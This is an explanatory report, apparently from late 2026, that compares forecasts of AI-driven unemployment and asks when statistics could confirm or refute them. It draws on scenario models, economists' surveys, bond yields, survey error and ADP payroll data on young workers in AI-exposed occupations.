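The three scenarios are hard to tell apart until 2028. In mid-2026, AI does 1.4% of the economy's tasks in all of them, because Korinek and colleagues start each one from the same measurements of AI use. The abilities of AI and firms' use of it then follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly at first. Those curves imply that at the start of 2028 AI would do about 2% of tasks in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one. Two years later the figures are 4%, 12% and 30%. Firms also take time to lay people off, so differences in unemployment between the scenarios would appear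 later than differences in AI use.

This pattern results partly from the curve shapes that Korinek and colleagues chose, and a sudden jump in what AI can do would separate the paths sooner. But any forecast in which firms adopt AI gradually from today's low level would have a similar period when mild and extreme outcomes look alike.

How quickly investors supply capital and how quickly pay adjusts are assumptions unrelated to AI, but they change the results a great deal. In the extreme scenario, average pay is 9.7% higher than without AI, but it would be 9.2% lower if capital arrived slowly and 30.1% higher if capital were unlimited. In the same scenario, if pay adjusted at once, unemployment would be only 3.1%, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, they would earn 2.8% more, but unemployment would reach 15.2%.

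The model could understate the damage because it leaves out recessions, in which laid-off workers spend less and other people lose their jobs too. It could also understate the gains, because research speeds up very little in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The model's assumptions include any gains from AI improving itself.

To see which scenario the public expects, Korinek and colleagues fed responses from a survey of 10,980 American adults into the model. Respondents estimated, for example, when AI could run a small online business and how long a displaced worker would take to find a new kind of job. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and 4.2% fewer cognitive jobs. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for this calculation.

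### Job losses over ten to thirty years

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) look much further ahead, to the mid-2050s, to work out how AI would affect the federal budget in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* They also decline to give probabilities, which they consider "exceedingly difficult" to assign. Their scenarios add to the CBO's projections, which already assume that AI will raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade.

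| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising tide | 0.5 points | No change | No change | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | No change | No change | The top fifth |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | +1 point | −1 point | The top fifth |
| Capital wins | 1 point | +2 points | −4 points | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

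Dynan and colleagues describe the last scenario as a 6% reduction in the number of workers. If participation starts near 62%, a four-point fall alone would cut the labour force by more than 6%, and the extra unemployment would bring the reduction in workers to about 8%. That would still be slow, at about a quarter of a per cent a year.

Their worst case for participation is almost the same as the economists' median forecast in the rapid scenario, in which AI would lower participation by 4.2 points by 2050. A decline spread over thirty years would also lead to fewer layoffs than a sudden one. If firms needed fewer accountants each year, for example, some accountants would retire and fewer students would choose accounting.

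A separate Brookings study projects a faster change. In its disruptive scenarios, labor force participation drops by 3%, leaving about 6 million fewer people working by 2036, according to Fortune (2026). The COVID-19 pandemic caused a similar drop, but this one would probably be permanent.

In August 2025, Goldman Sachs said it was sceptical that AI would greatly reduce employment over the next decade. It expected unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers moved to new jobs, according to Transformer. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2030.

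Of the three scenarios that Amodei's own company published, only the extreme one reaches that range, and it barely does. His forecast has not come true so far, as overall unemployment was still generally steady in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit. But if AI use follows anything like the curves in Korinek and colleagues' model, a rise would not be visible yet, so the forecast can't be judged until nearer 2030.

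Economists' opinions have become harder to summarise. In May 2026, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of American economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, according to Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

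Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has made both very small and very large forecasts. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.55% over the next decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Karger and colleagues report an earlier version of his estimate as 0.07 percentage points a year. In April 2026, he was unconvinced by Amodei's warning that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear (MIT 2026, *Business Insider*, a notice about an interview).

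In October 2026, Acemoglu said on 60 Minutes that American unemployment could triple over the next decade. He called this a worst case if the country did nothing to change course, as NDTV's *Unemployment May Triple In US* reports. He said the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took 80 years, whereas AI was changing many sectors at once within a year or two. Tripling from about 4% would take unemployment to 12%, almost the same as in Anthropic's extreme scenario but perhaps six years later.

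Acemoglu's two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because one is a central estimate and the other is a worst case. AI can also displace many people without adding much to output, if it does their work only slightly more cheaply. Korinek and colleagues simulated a milder version of this. In their simulation, AI is as capable as in the substantial scenario, but it nearly always replaces the worker, creates no new tasks and arrives while capital is scarce. GDP was 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income fell by 4.3% of GDP.

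Acemoglu's productivity estimate also assumes that most of the tasks AI could affect are low in value or hard to automate reliably. He told 60 Minutes that he doesn't know what AI will be able to do in 15 years. AI that met any of the stricter definitions of AGI would make most of those tasks easy to automate, so the 0.55% is not a forecast of AGI's effect.

The same NDTV article reports a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that AI could force 11 million American workers into new careers by 2035. The economists' 10 million are people who leave the labour force altogether by 2050. An accountant who retrains as a nurse would be included in McKinsey's figure but not in the economists'.

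### What interest rates imply

Unlike forecasters, investors lose money when they are wrong. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades. Halperin is also one of Karger's co-authors.

Their argument concerns real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now and may want to borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to save either. If many people thought either of these things, lenders would be scarce and interest rates would have to rise. In a standard model:

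real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (dislike of uneven spending over time × expected growth in spending per person)

If impatience is 1%, the dislike of uneven spending is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 1.5% a year gives a real interest rate of 2.5%, and growth of 15% gives 16%. Long-term real rates were nowhere near 16% in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction soon. Anyone who disagreed could have made money by betting that long-term bond prices would fall.

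Low interest rates count against a widespread expectation of explosive growth, but not against the milder forecasts, which could still involve millions of lost jobs. The yield on a 30-year bond is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over those 30 years. If everyone expected growth to rise by ten points from 2036 to 2056, that yield would rise by nearly seven points. If investors thought there was a 20% chance of this, it would rise by more than one point, which should be noticeable. The economists' rapid scenario has a 14% chance and raises growth by only about one point, so it would add about a seventh of a point to the yield, too little to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements.

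The effect on jobs could also weaken the link. An accountant who expects to lose her salary to AI in five years has good reason to save now. If enough workers did the same, their saving would hold interest rates down, even though they expected AGI to make other people rich. Dynan and colleagues add that faster growth could attract foreign capital, which would also hold rates down.

In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how American bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average. In the standard model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But a few releases over two years are a small sample, and investors may have expected even better models.

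Economists who model AI don't agree on how much interest rates would respond. The CBO assumes that rates would rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth rises by 13 percentage points, but the return on capital after depreciation rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. They explain that their model doesn't yet link the return to growth, and that adding that link could raise the return substantially.

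Bond yields had risen by autumn 2026, when an NDTV Profit headline warned that soaring yields threatened Wall Street's enthusiasm for AI. This is weak evidence that investors had started to expect AGI. Ordinary yields include expected inflation, which is not part of the argument, and the federal government was borrowing heavily. Fortune also points out that spending on chips and data centres can raise interest rates by itself. Companies have to borrow for data centres now, whatever the later effect on growth.

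### Which differences come from AI and which from economics

The forecasts are easiest to compare on unemployment, although some of them concern the American rate itself and others the change in it.

| Forecast or scenario | Date | Unemployment | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | During the move to new jobs | Up about half a point | Expected |
| Economists, overall | 2030 and 2050 | 5% | Median forecast |
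| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 2030 and 2050 | 6% | 14% chance of rapid progress |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Start of 2030 | 11.9% | Not stated |
| Dynan and colleagues, "capital wins" | Mid-2050s | Up 2 points | Not stated |
| Acemoglu | About 2036 | Triple | Worst case |
| Amodei | Mid-2026 to mid-2030 | 10–20% | "Could" happen |

The economists' rapid scenario assumes more capable AI than Anthropic's extreme one, with AI surpassing people at most physical tasks as well as cognitive ones. Yet economists expect 6% unemployment and 3.3% growth in 2030, while Anthropic's model gives 11.9% and 15.4%. This is the largest gap between the forecasts that differences in AI capability cannot explain.

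Slower deployment explains part of the gap between economists' forecasts and Anthropic's extreme scenario. But economists expected people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours by 2030 if progress was rapid, up from about 3% in 2024. In Anthropic's scenario, AI does 30% of all tasks. These measures differ, because a person is still working during an hour of AI use. Even so, economists seem to expect fairly heavy use of AI, but with far fewer workers replaced and much smaller gains from each use than in the scenario.

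Forecasts also differ in how quickly they assume pay adjusts, which is a purely economic assumption. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, changing this assumption alone moves unemployment between 3.1% and 15.2%. The effect of AGI would therefore appear in accountants' salaries if pay falls quickly, and in layoffs if pay holds up.

Amodei and Goldman Sachs differ partly over AI itself, since Amodei expects very capable AI in 2026 or 2027, earlier than most forecasts of AGI. They also differ over economics, since Goldman Sachs expects displaced workers to find new jobs fairly soon, as they did after earlier technologies. Acemoglu's estimate of productivity gains is low mainly because of what he assumes AI can do reliably. His worst case depends more on whether companies and governments choose to keep people in work.

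Very capable AI would therefore settle only some of these arguments. If AI matched the rapid scenario at the end of 2030, Amodei would have been largely right about the technology, but the median economist would still expect unemployment of 6% in 2050.

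## How soon could statistics confirm or refute these forecasts?

If unemployment tripled by 2036, as in Acemoglu's worst case, the rise would be obvious without statistical analysis. If it rose by half a percentage point while displaced workers changed jobs, as Goldman Sachs expects, economists might never agree that AI was responsible. Detecting an effect requires finding a change too large to be noise and showing that AI caused it. Of the two hypothetical forecasters in the first calculation, one allowed two years for both steps together and the other allowed five.

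### Seeing a change above the noise

The American unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. A different sample would give a slightly different rate, and the standard error measures the typical size of such differences. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*, the rate rose by 0.12 points in September 2025, less than the 0.21-point change needed for statistical significance at the 90% level. That threshold is 1.645 standard errors, so the standard error of a one-month change is about 0.13 points.

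The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. By convention, "usually" means 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × 0.13 ≈ 0.36 points

The 1.96 limits the false-positive rate to 5 percent, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detecting a real effect to 80 percent.

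A true rise of 0.1 points is less than a third of the minimum detectable effect. Survey estimates would show a significant rise only about 12% of the time, and more than a fifth of the time they would show a fall. Detecting the rise reliably would take about 13 times as much data. Analysts can average many months, but this helps less than it would with independent samples, because each household answers up to eight times and consecutive months include some of the same people. Analysts would probably need two or three years of data on each side of the rise.

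At the other extreme is Anthropic's scenario, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed at the start of 2030. The closest published group is college graduates aged 25 and over. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* gives a standard error of 0.13 points for their unemployment rate. Between two months at least 17 months apart, whose samples don't overlap, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(0.13² + 0.13²), or about 0.5 points. The unemployment rate in the extreme scenario is 15 points higher than in the modest one, a difference about 30 times the minimum detectable effect. Even if the rise were spread evenly over three and a half years, it would add about 0.4 points a month and be detectable within a quarter.

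Several months of data are more informative than one. Between January 2024 and March 2026, the unemployment rate had only two statistically significant one-month changes. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) recommends looking for changes of at least 0.3 percentage points over three months, and finds four such episodes between early 2022 and September 2025.

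Sampling error is the smaller problem, though. Unemployment also rises and falls with recessions, oil prices and interest rates, and no survey, however large, can average those away. It averaged 4.5% in the 1950s, 7.3% in the 1980s and 6.2% in the 2010s. The averages for the seven decades from the 1950s to the 2010s have a standard deviation of about 0.94 points. If AI raised unemployment permanently, the smallest rise that would usually show up in the national rate alone is roughly:

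2.8 × 0.94 × √(1/7 + 1 ÷ decades since the rise)

| Years of data after the rise | Smallest rise usually detectable |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 2.1 points |
| 30 | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 1.0 point |

These figures are rough because they rest on only seven decades of data. The limit of one point exists because the historical record is short, and waiting longer won't lengthen that record. Goldman Sachs's forecast of half a point is below the limit, and the extra point that economists expect if AI progress is rapid is right at it. Two extra points, the largest rise in the scenarios of Dynan and colleagues, would take a little over twenty years to establish.

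An eight-point rise in the US unemployment rate, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, would be obvious almost at once. Since 1948 the monthly rate has gone above 10% only in 1982–83 and in 2020, and the cause was widely understood both times.

### How good the data were in 2026

The other headline figure, the number of jobs on company payrolls, comes from a survey of employers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises it repeatedly. The Bureau first reported that employers had added 29,000 jobs in September 2026. Its report of 6 November, *The Employment Situation* (2026), raised that to 60,000. The next report cut it to 3,000, and cut October's gain from 165,000 to 144,000, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). The first estimate for November was a loss of 6,000 jobs. Since the margin of error is about 122,000 either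 way, the true figure could be a loss of 100,000 or a gain of 100,000.

In Anthropic's substantial scenario, cognitive jobs fall by 3.9% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That is about four million jobs, or 94,000 a month. One month's losses would be smaller than the monthly margin of error, but a year's losses would be far larger than the margin for a year. They would still be hard to find, because other occupations would be growing and the payroll survey sorts jobs by the employer's industry, so an accountant who works for a hospital counts as a health care job.

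Once a year the Bureau corrects its payroll estimates against unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs but arrive months later. Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, explains in *Measuring Payroll Employment* (2026) that the records for the first quarter of a year come out in September, and the Bureau adds them to its official estimates the following February. The correction in February 2026 lowered the estimate of jobs in March 2025 by 0.5%. The preliminary correction for March 2026 was only 79,000 jobs, but it was the seventh downward correction in eight years, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Growth Marked Down 79,000 In Preliminary Estimate*.

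Decker also found that monthly revisions were more than twice as large in 2020–2025 as in 2015–2019, though still small as a share of all jobs. A survey of existing employers can't count firms that have just opened or closed, so the Bureau estimates their effect with a model, whose estimates have recently made up well over half of reported job growth. The model relies mainly on about five years of past data. If AGI let new firms open with two employees instead of ten, the model would probably overstate hiring until the insurance records became available. Since February 2026 it has also used current survey results, which should reduce the error a little.

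Response rates to the surveys fell between 2015 and 2025, from 87% to 69% for households and from 62% to 42% for employers, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The household rate was 64% in November 2025, just after a government shutdown had cancelled October's household survey. That was the lowest rate in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* The Bureau used to require enough precision to detect a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate, but in April 2025 it relaxed the requirement to 0.3 points.

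Decker distinguishes the employers' response rate from the collection rate, which covers only businesses that have agreed to take part and still answer from time to time. The collection rate can stay high while more and more businesses refuse, so it matters which rate a figure shows.

Lower response would only slightly reduce the precision of the national unemployment rate. If the household response rate fell from 69% to 50%, the smaller sample would raise the minimum detectable effect from 0.36 percentage points to about 0.42. Bias would be a bigger problem. If people who had lost their jobs to AI were less willing to answer the survey, the measured rate would be too low however many others answered. GAO reports that studies have found little bias of this kind, but none of them covers the years since 2021. The Bureau plans to let households answer online from 2027, which may raise response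 but could also shift the figures slightly just when economists are looking for an effect of AI. The Bureau is also short of money. Mint's *US jobs report* (2026), an opinion column, puts the fall in its funding since 2010 at well over 20% after inflation.

Population estimates cause another kind of error. Updated estimates of who lives in the United States accounted for 0.4 points of the 0.62-point measured fall in the labour force participation rate in the year to March 2026, and the remaining 0.22 points were too small to be statistically significant. In the economists' rapid scenario, AI lowers participation by 4.2 points by 2050, or less than 0.2 points a year, so AI would take more than two years to move the rate as much as this one routine update did.

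The surveys are least precise for small groups, where the effects of AI may appear first. After refusals, the household survey reaches roughly one adult in 3,400. If the country has 100,000 accountants aged 22 to 25, about 30 of them are in the sample, which is too few to measure a 10% fall in employment.

Payroll companies have far more data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. Its main sample has 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, 70 to 100 times as many workers as the household survey reaches. The data are also available quickly, as the August 2026 edition runs to June. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the same trends between editions.

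The ADP sample overrepresents manufacturing, larger firms and occupations exposed to AI. Job titles are missing for about 30% of records, though the researchers fill some gaps from the same worker's other months. They also follow only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so they miss jobs at new firms and job losses at firms that closed. The pattern they find is stronger at ADP's clients than in national surveys, perhaps because the surveys are too noisy to show it or because ADP's clients are unusual.

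### Attributing a change to AI

A larger sample doesn't show what caused a change. Companies in the information industry, which includes film studios and telecoms as well as software publishers, employed 120,000 fewer people in September 2026 than a year earlier, with a margin of error of about 40,000. The fall over the last month alone was within the margin of error, and the fall over three months was barely outside it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by industry, monthly changes, with confidence intervals* (2026). The fall over the year is therefore real, and its size and timing would fit an explanation based on AI. But someone who knew only the totals might also have blamed AI for the larger loss in government, 216,000 jobs over the same year. Most of those jobs went in October 2025, when federal workers who had accepted an offer to resign left the payroll.

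In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Berger (2026) advises against attributing movements in such broad indicators to AI at all. Berger expects AI to change the labour market over "years and probably decades", through a long series of sometimes rapid changes in particular jobs. If so, the national figures could show little change throughout.

Most researchers therefore compare occupations with high and low AI exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accounting jobs fall by 4% over four years while plumbing jobs grow by 6%. If accounting would have grown as fast as plumbing without AI, then AI has reduced the number of accounting jobs by 1 − 0.96 ÷ 1.06, or about 9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this kind of calculation for young workers in exposed occupations and find a 19% shortfall.

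The weak point is the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have grown alike. Researchers can test it on the years before the technology existed, and the results are mixed. More and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, particularly during the pandemic, when employers kept more of their knowledge workers, so part of any later fall could be a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen well below it.

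Other causes could also have hurt exposed occupations more. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which hurt the technology firms that employ many young programmers, and remote work may have made it easier to send some jobs abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test both explanations. For workers aged 22 to 25, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations hardly changes when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and shrinks from 18 points to 15 when they allow for its suitability for remote work.

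Controlling for education halves the gap, to 9 points. With all three controls it is 8 points, with a standard error of 5.7. The minimum detectable effect is then about 16 points, and a study of this size would miss a true effect of 10 points more often than not. It is also unclear whether to control for education. If graduates are doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, the control removes a difference that AI didn't cause, but if AI replaces graduates because it has learned what universities teach, the control removes part of the real effect. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which is true.

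The pattern of job losses can help show whether AI caused them, even when their size can't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers lose ground mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The pattern would be much more striking in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where unemployment is 17.9% among cognitive workers and 11.9% overall, which implies a rate of about 2% for everyone else. Ordinary recessions usually hit construction and factory workers hard, so high unemployment among accountants during a shortage of plumbers would point to AI even without a careful study.

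A deeper limitation of comparing occupations is that it measures only how much worse exposed workers did than others, so it can't detect an effect that everyone shares. If displaced accountants retrain as plumbers, plumbing jobs grow faster, and the gap in employment exaggerates the number of jobs that AI destroyed. The new plumbers may also push down plumbers' pay, in which case the gap in pay understates how much AI has reduced pay. The method works today because AI is limited enough to leave some occupations unexposed, but with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) there would be none left to compare with.

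Researchers can compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but firms choose whether to adopt, so differences in employment may have other causes. A growing firm may buy AI and hire people for the same reason, and a struggling one may buy it to cut costs. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect better AI next year, so jobs could disappear before any AI is in use.

Immigration and retirement also affect participation, which makes forecasts about it harder to test. The American labour force was about a million people smaller in November 2026 than a year earlier. IBTimes UK reports that economists pointed to retirements and tighter immigration, but the official figures can't show why people left. A demographer can estimate how many people should have retired, but the economists who made the forecasts already differ from the Congressional Budget Office by three points for 2050,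 which is most of the 4.2-point drop they expect from rapid AI progress.

### How long earlier shocks took to establish

Imports from China grew quickly after the country joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American factories employed about 17 million people in 2000 and 14 million by 2004, so the losses were visible within a few years. But a recession and rising factory productivity could also have contributed to them. The study that persuaded most economists that imports were an important cause, *The China Syndrome* by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, appeared in 2013. It compared local areas whose industries competed with Chinese goods with areas whose industries didn't, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to imports.

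To separate the effect of imports from changes in American demand, "The China Syndrome" used China's exports to eight other rich countries, on the assumption that a rise everywhere reflected changes in China. Researchers studying AI have no good equivalent yet, because the same models became available almost everywhere at once. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer came close to an experiment, but a brief interruption shows how much firms depend on AI, not how many people they would employ without it.

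The effects of industrial robots took longer to measure. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used American data from 1990 to 2007 to estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. The effect on jobs remained in dispute, because a German study by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs had made up for the factory jobs that robots replaced.

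Friedrich Engels described the misery of British factory workers in 1845, but economic historians were still arguing about their wages in the 1980s, when one well-known estimate had real wages nearly doubling between 1820 and 1850. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) concluded that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Some historians still think wages rose sooner.

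| Shock | Start | Study that did most to establish its effect | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, United States | 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization | Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013 | 12 |
| Industrial robots, United States | 1990, the start of the period studied | Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020 | 30 |
| Wage stagnation in industrial Britain | About 1780 | Allen, 2009 | About 230 |

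The British delay is a poor guide to AI, since nobody in 1840 published national income or average wages and historians had to reconstruct both. Much of the delay in measuring the effects of robots and imports was avoidable, since both data sets ended in 2007 but the studies came out six and 13 years later. Economists are now watching for effects of AI as they happen, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results less than three years after ChatGPT was released. But they describe their findings as early indicators and say they have not estimated what AI caused. Faster data have reduced the time needed to detect a change much more than the time needed to identify its cause.

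Two years is a generous estimate of the time needed to detect an effect as large as the one in Anthropic's extreme scenario. For an effect the size of the China shock, which destroyed many jobs in some places and few in others, ten years seems more realistic, although that figure is based largely on one precedent. The five years allowed by the fifty-year forecaster would then be too short, unless AI reached some places or firms well before others, so that economists could compare them cleanly.

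### When each forecast falls due

A forecast of mass unemployment from AI is easier to refute than to confirm. If unemployment is 4% in 2030 and participation has held up, the forecast was wrong, whatever the reason unemployment is low. If unemployment is 12%, economists still have to show that AI was the cause. Participation matters because unemployment can fall while people are leaving the labour force, as in November 2026, when the rate fell from 4.1% to 4% and the labour force shrank by 178,000.

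Most forecasts are probabilities, though, so a single outcome rarely shows which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance that unemployment will pass 10% by mid-2030, another gives 2%, and you trust them equally. If it doesn't happen, your confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to 42%, because both thought it unlikely. If it does happen, your confidence in the first should rise to 94%. Years without large changes in employment therefore weaken forecasts of early effects only slowly, but a single year of dramatic change could discredit forecasts of late effects.

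The same reasoning applies to dates. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, so its absence that year would not be surprising. They gave it only a 10% chance by 2037, which can be tested much sooner. If every occupation could be automated by then, the forecast would look very poor.

Official figures would arrive soon after most of these dates. The unemployment rate for January 2030 should come out that February, if there is no government shutdown, and the corrected count of jobs for March 2030 should come out in February 2031. The table does not include the time economists would need to agree on what caused any change.

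| Due | Forecast or scenario | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario: 11.9% unemployment at the start of the year | Unemployment below about 6%, with participation steady |
| 2030 | Amodei: AI could push unemployment to 10–20% by the middle of the year | Unemployment never comes near 10%, though he said only that it "could" |
| 2030 | Economists: median unemployment of 5% | Unemployment above 10%, mostly among desk workers |
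| 2036 | Acemoglu's worst case: unemployment triples if the country does nothing | Unemployment stays near 4% without new policies to protect jobs |
| 2036 | The imaginary ten-year forecaster: proof that AGI has cut wages | Firms have used AGI for years, and pay in exposed occupations has kept up with other pay |
| 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute experts: median date for AGI | AGI within the next few years; its absence in 2050 would count for little |
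| 2050 | Economists: median participation of 58.3% | Participation still around 62%, or below 50% |
| 2116 | Grace and colleagues' respondents: 50% chance of full automation of labour | Every occupation can be automated before 2037 |

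## What have the data shown up to the end of 2026?

The earliest of those forecasts is for 2030, so the data up to December 2026 can't settle any of them. The national figures show no sign of mass job losses so far. But employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of other young people, and economists disagree about how much of that gap AI caused.

### The national figures

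The American unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. In October there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person, and new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. Mass layoffs in any occupation should have pushed those claims up within weeks.

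The participation rate fell to 61.8% in November, according to IBTimes UK, and the labour force shrank by about a million people over the year. If all of them had stayed in it and failed to find work, unemployment would have been about 4.6%, about the same as a year earlier.

Labor force participation has already fallen half as much as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected it to fall by 2030, but updated population estimates, retirements and tighter immigration probably account for more of the decline than AI does.

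Retirements and immigration also help explain why employers are adding so few jobs. *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, gives an average of 70,000 new jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025, when erratic trade policy discouraged hiring, but far below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024. Economists estimate that the country now needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024.

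Spending on AI data centres has helped factories and construction firms hire, and together they added 21,000 jobs in November. But economists told Reuters that uncertainty about AI and the war with Iran was stopping companies from filling vacancies. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in early 2027, partly because interest rates are higher and companies are using AI for work that people used to do.

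Average hourly pay in the US rose 3% in the year to November, the smallest rise in almost six years. Prices rose about 3.7% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less than a year before. Some economists predict that AGI will eventually cut real wages, but one year of falling real wages is weak evidence that this has begun, because real wages also fell in 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone was using AI at work.

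### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The most quoted count of AI job losses comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It tallies the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 announced cuts in November, the most for that month since 2022. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, or 28%. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), an article on a German financial site, puts the AI total for the first eleven months of 2026 at 142,393, about a fifth of all announced cuts.

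Challenger's count is a weak measure of what AI has done because it records announcements, and some announced cuts never happen. Employers also give the reasons themselves, and a company may impress investors more by saying it is replacing staff with AI than by admitting its sales are falling. The total attributed to AI is also small, at about one person in 1,200 in the labour force. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41% from the same months of 2025, so AI has not visibly increased announced cuts overall. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) contrasted the running count with labour data that gave it little support.

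The count also misses jobs that employers never advertise. In the New York Fed's survey, far more service firms had cut back their hiring because of AI than had laid anyone off. The Associated Press gives the example of Bartesian, which makes home cocktail machines. Its chief executive, Ryan Close, is limiting hiring because AI apps now do jobs such as forecasting, but he plans no layoffs, so the company adds nothing to Challenger's total. Close says AI lets him hire junior staff in place of senior executives, who have fallen from 50% to 10% of his staff in five years. In the largest study of the question, however, junior staff are the ones losing out.

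### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use ADP's payroll records to track the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, it fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

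Earlier editions led with estimates of 13% and then 16%, but those compared workers within the same firm, so they don't form a trend with the current 19%. The researchers switched to the simpler comparison because it needs no modelling choices. The within-firm estimates also depend on how the researchers clean the data, which is a reason for caution about any exact figure.

Employers produced the gap by hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people's rate of leaving those jobs fell at least as much as their rate of leaving other jobs, but a gap in hiring opened after 2022. Older workers show no comparable gap. A 40-year-old accountant would hardly have noticed a change in her job security, but a graduate hoping to join her firm would have found fewer openings.

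Even a 19% gap is too small to stand out in national figures. In 2022, exposed occupations employed about 57% of the workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample, so the missing jobs come to about 12% of employment at that age. That age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. If AI caused the whole gap and the rest of the country were like ADP's clients, the missing jobs would be about 1% of all jobs, and some of the people who didn't get them found other work.

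Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, which halves when they control for education. But the gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which is hard to explain by problems specific to graduates. However, in occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell whether or not AI was much use there, which fits a problem affecting graduates better than an effect of AI.

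The end of the pandemic hiring boom accounts for only part of the decline. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the boom and have since lost about 30, so about 17 points need another explanation.

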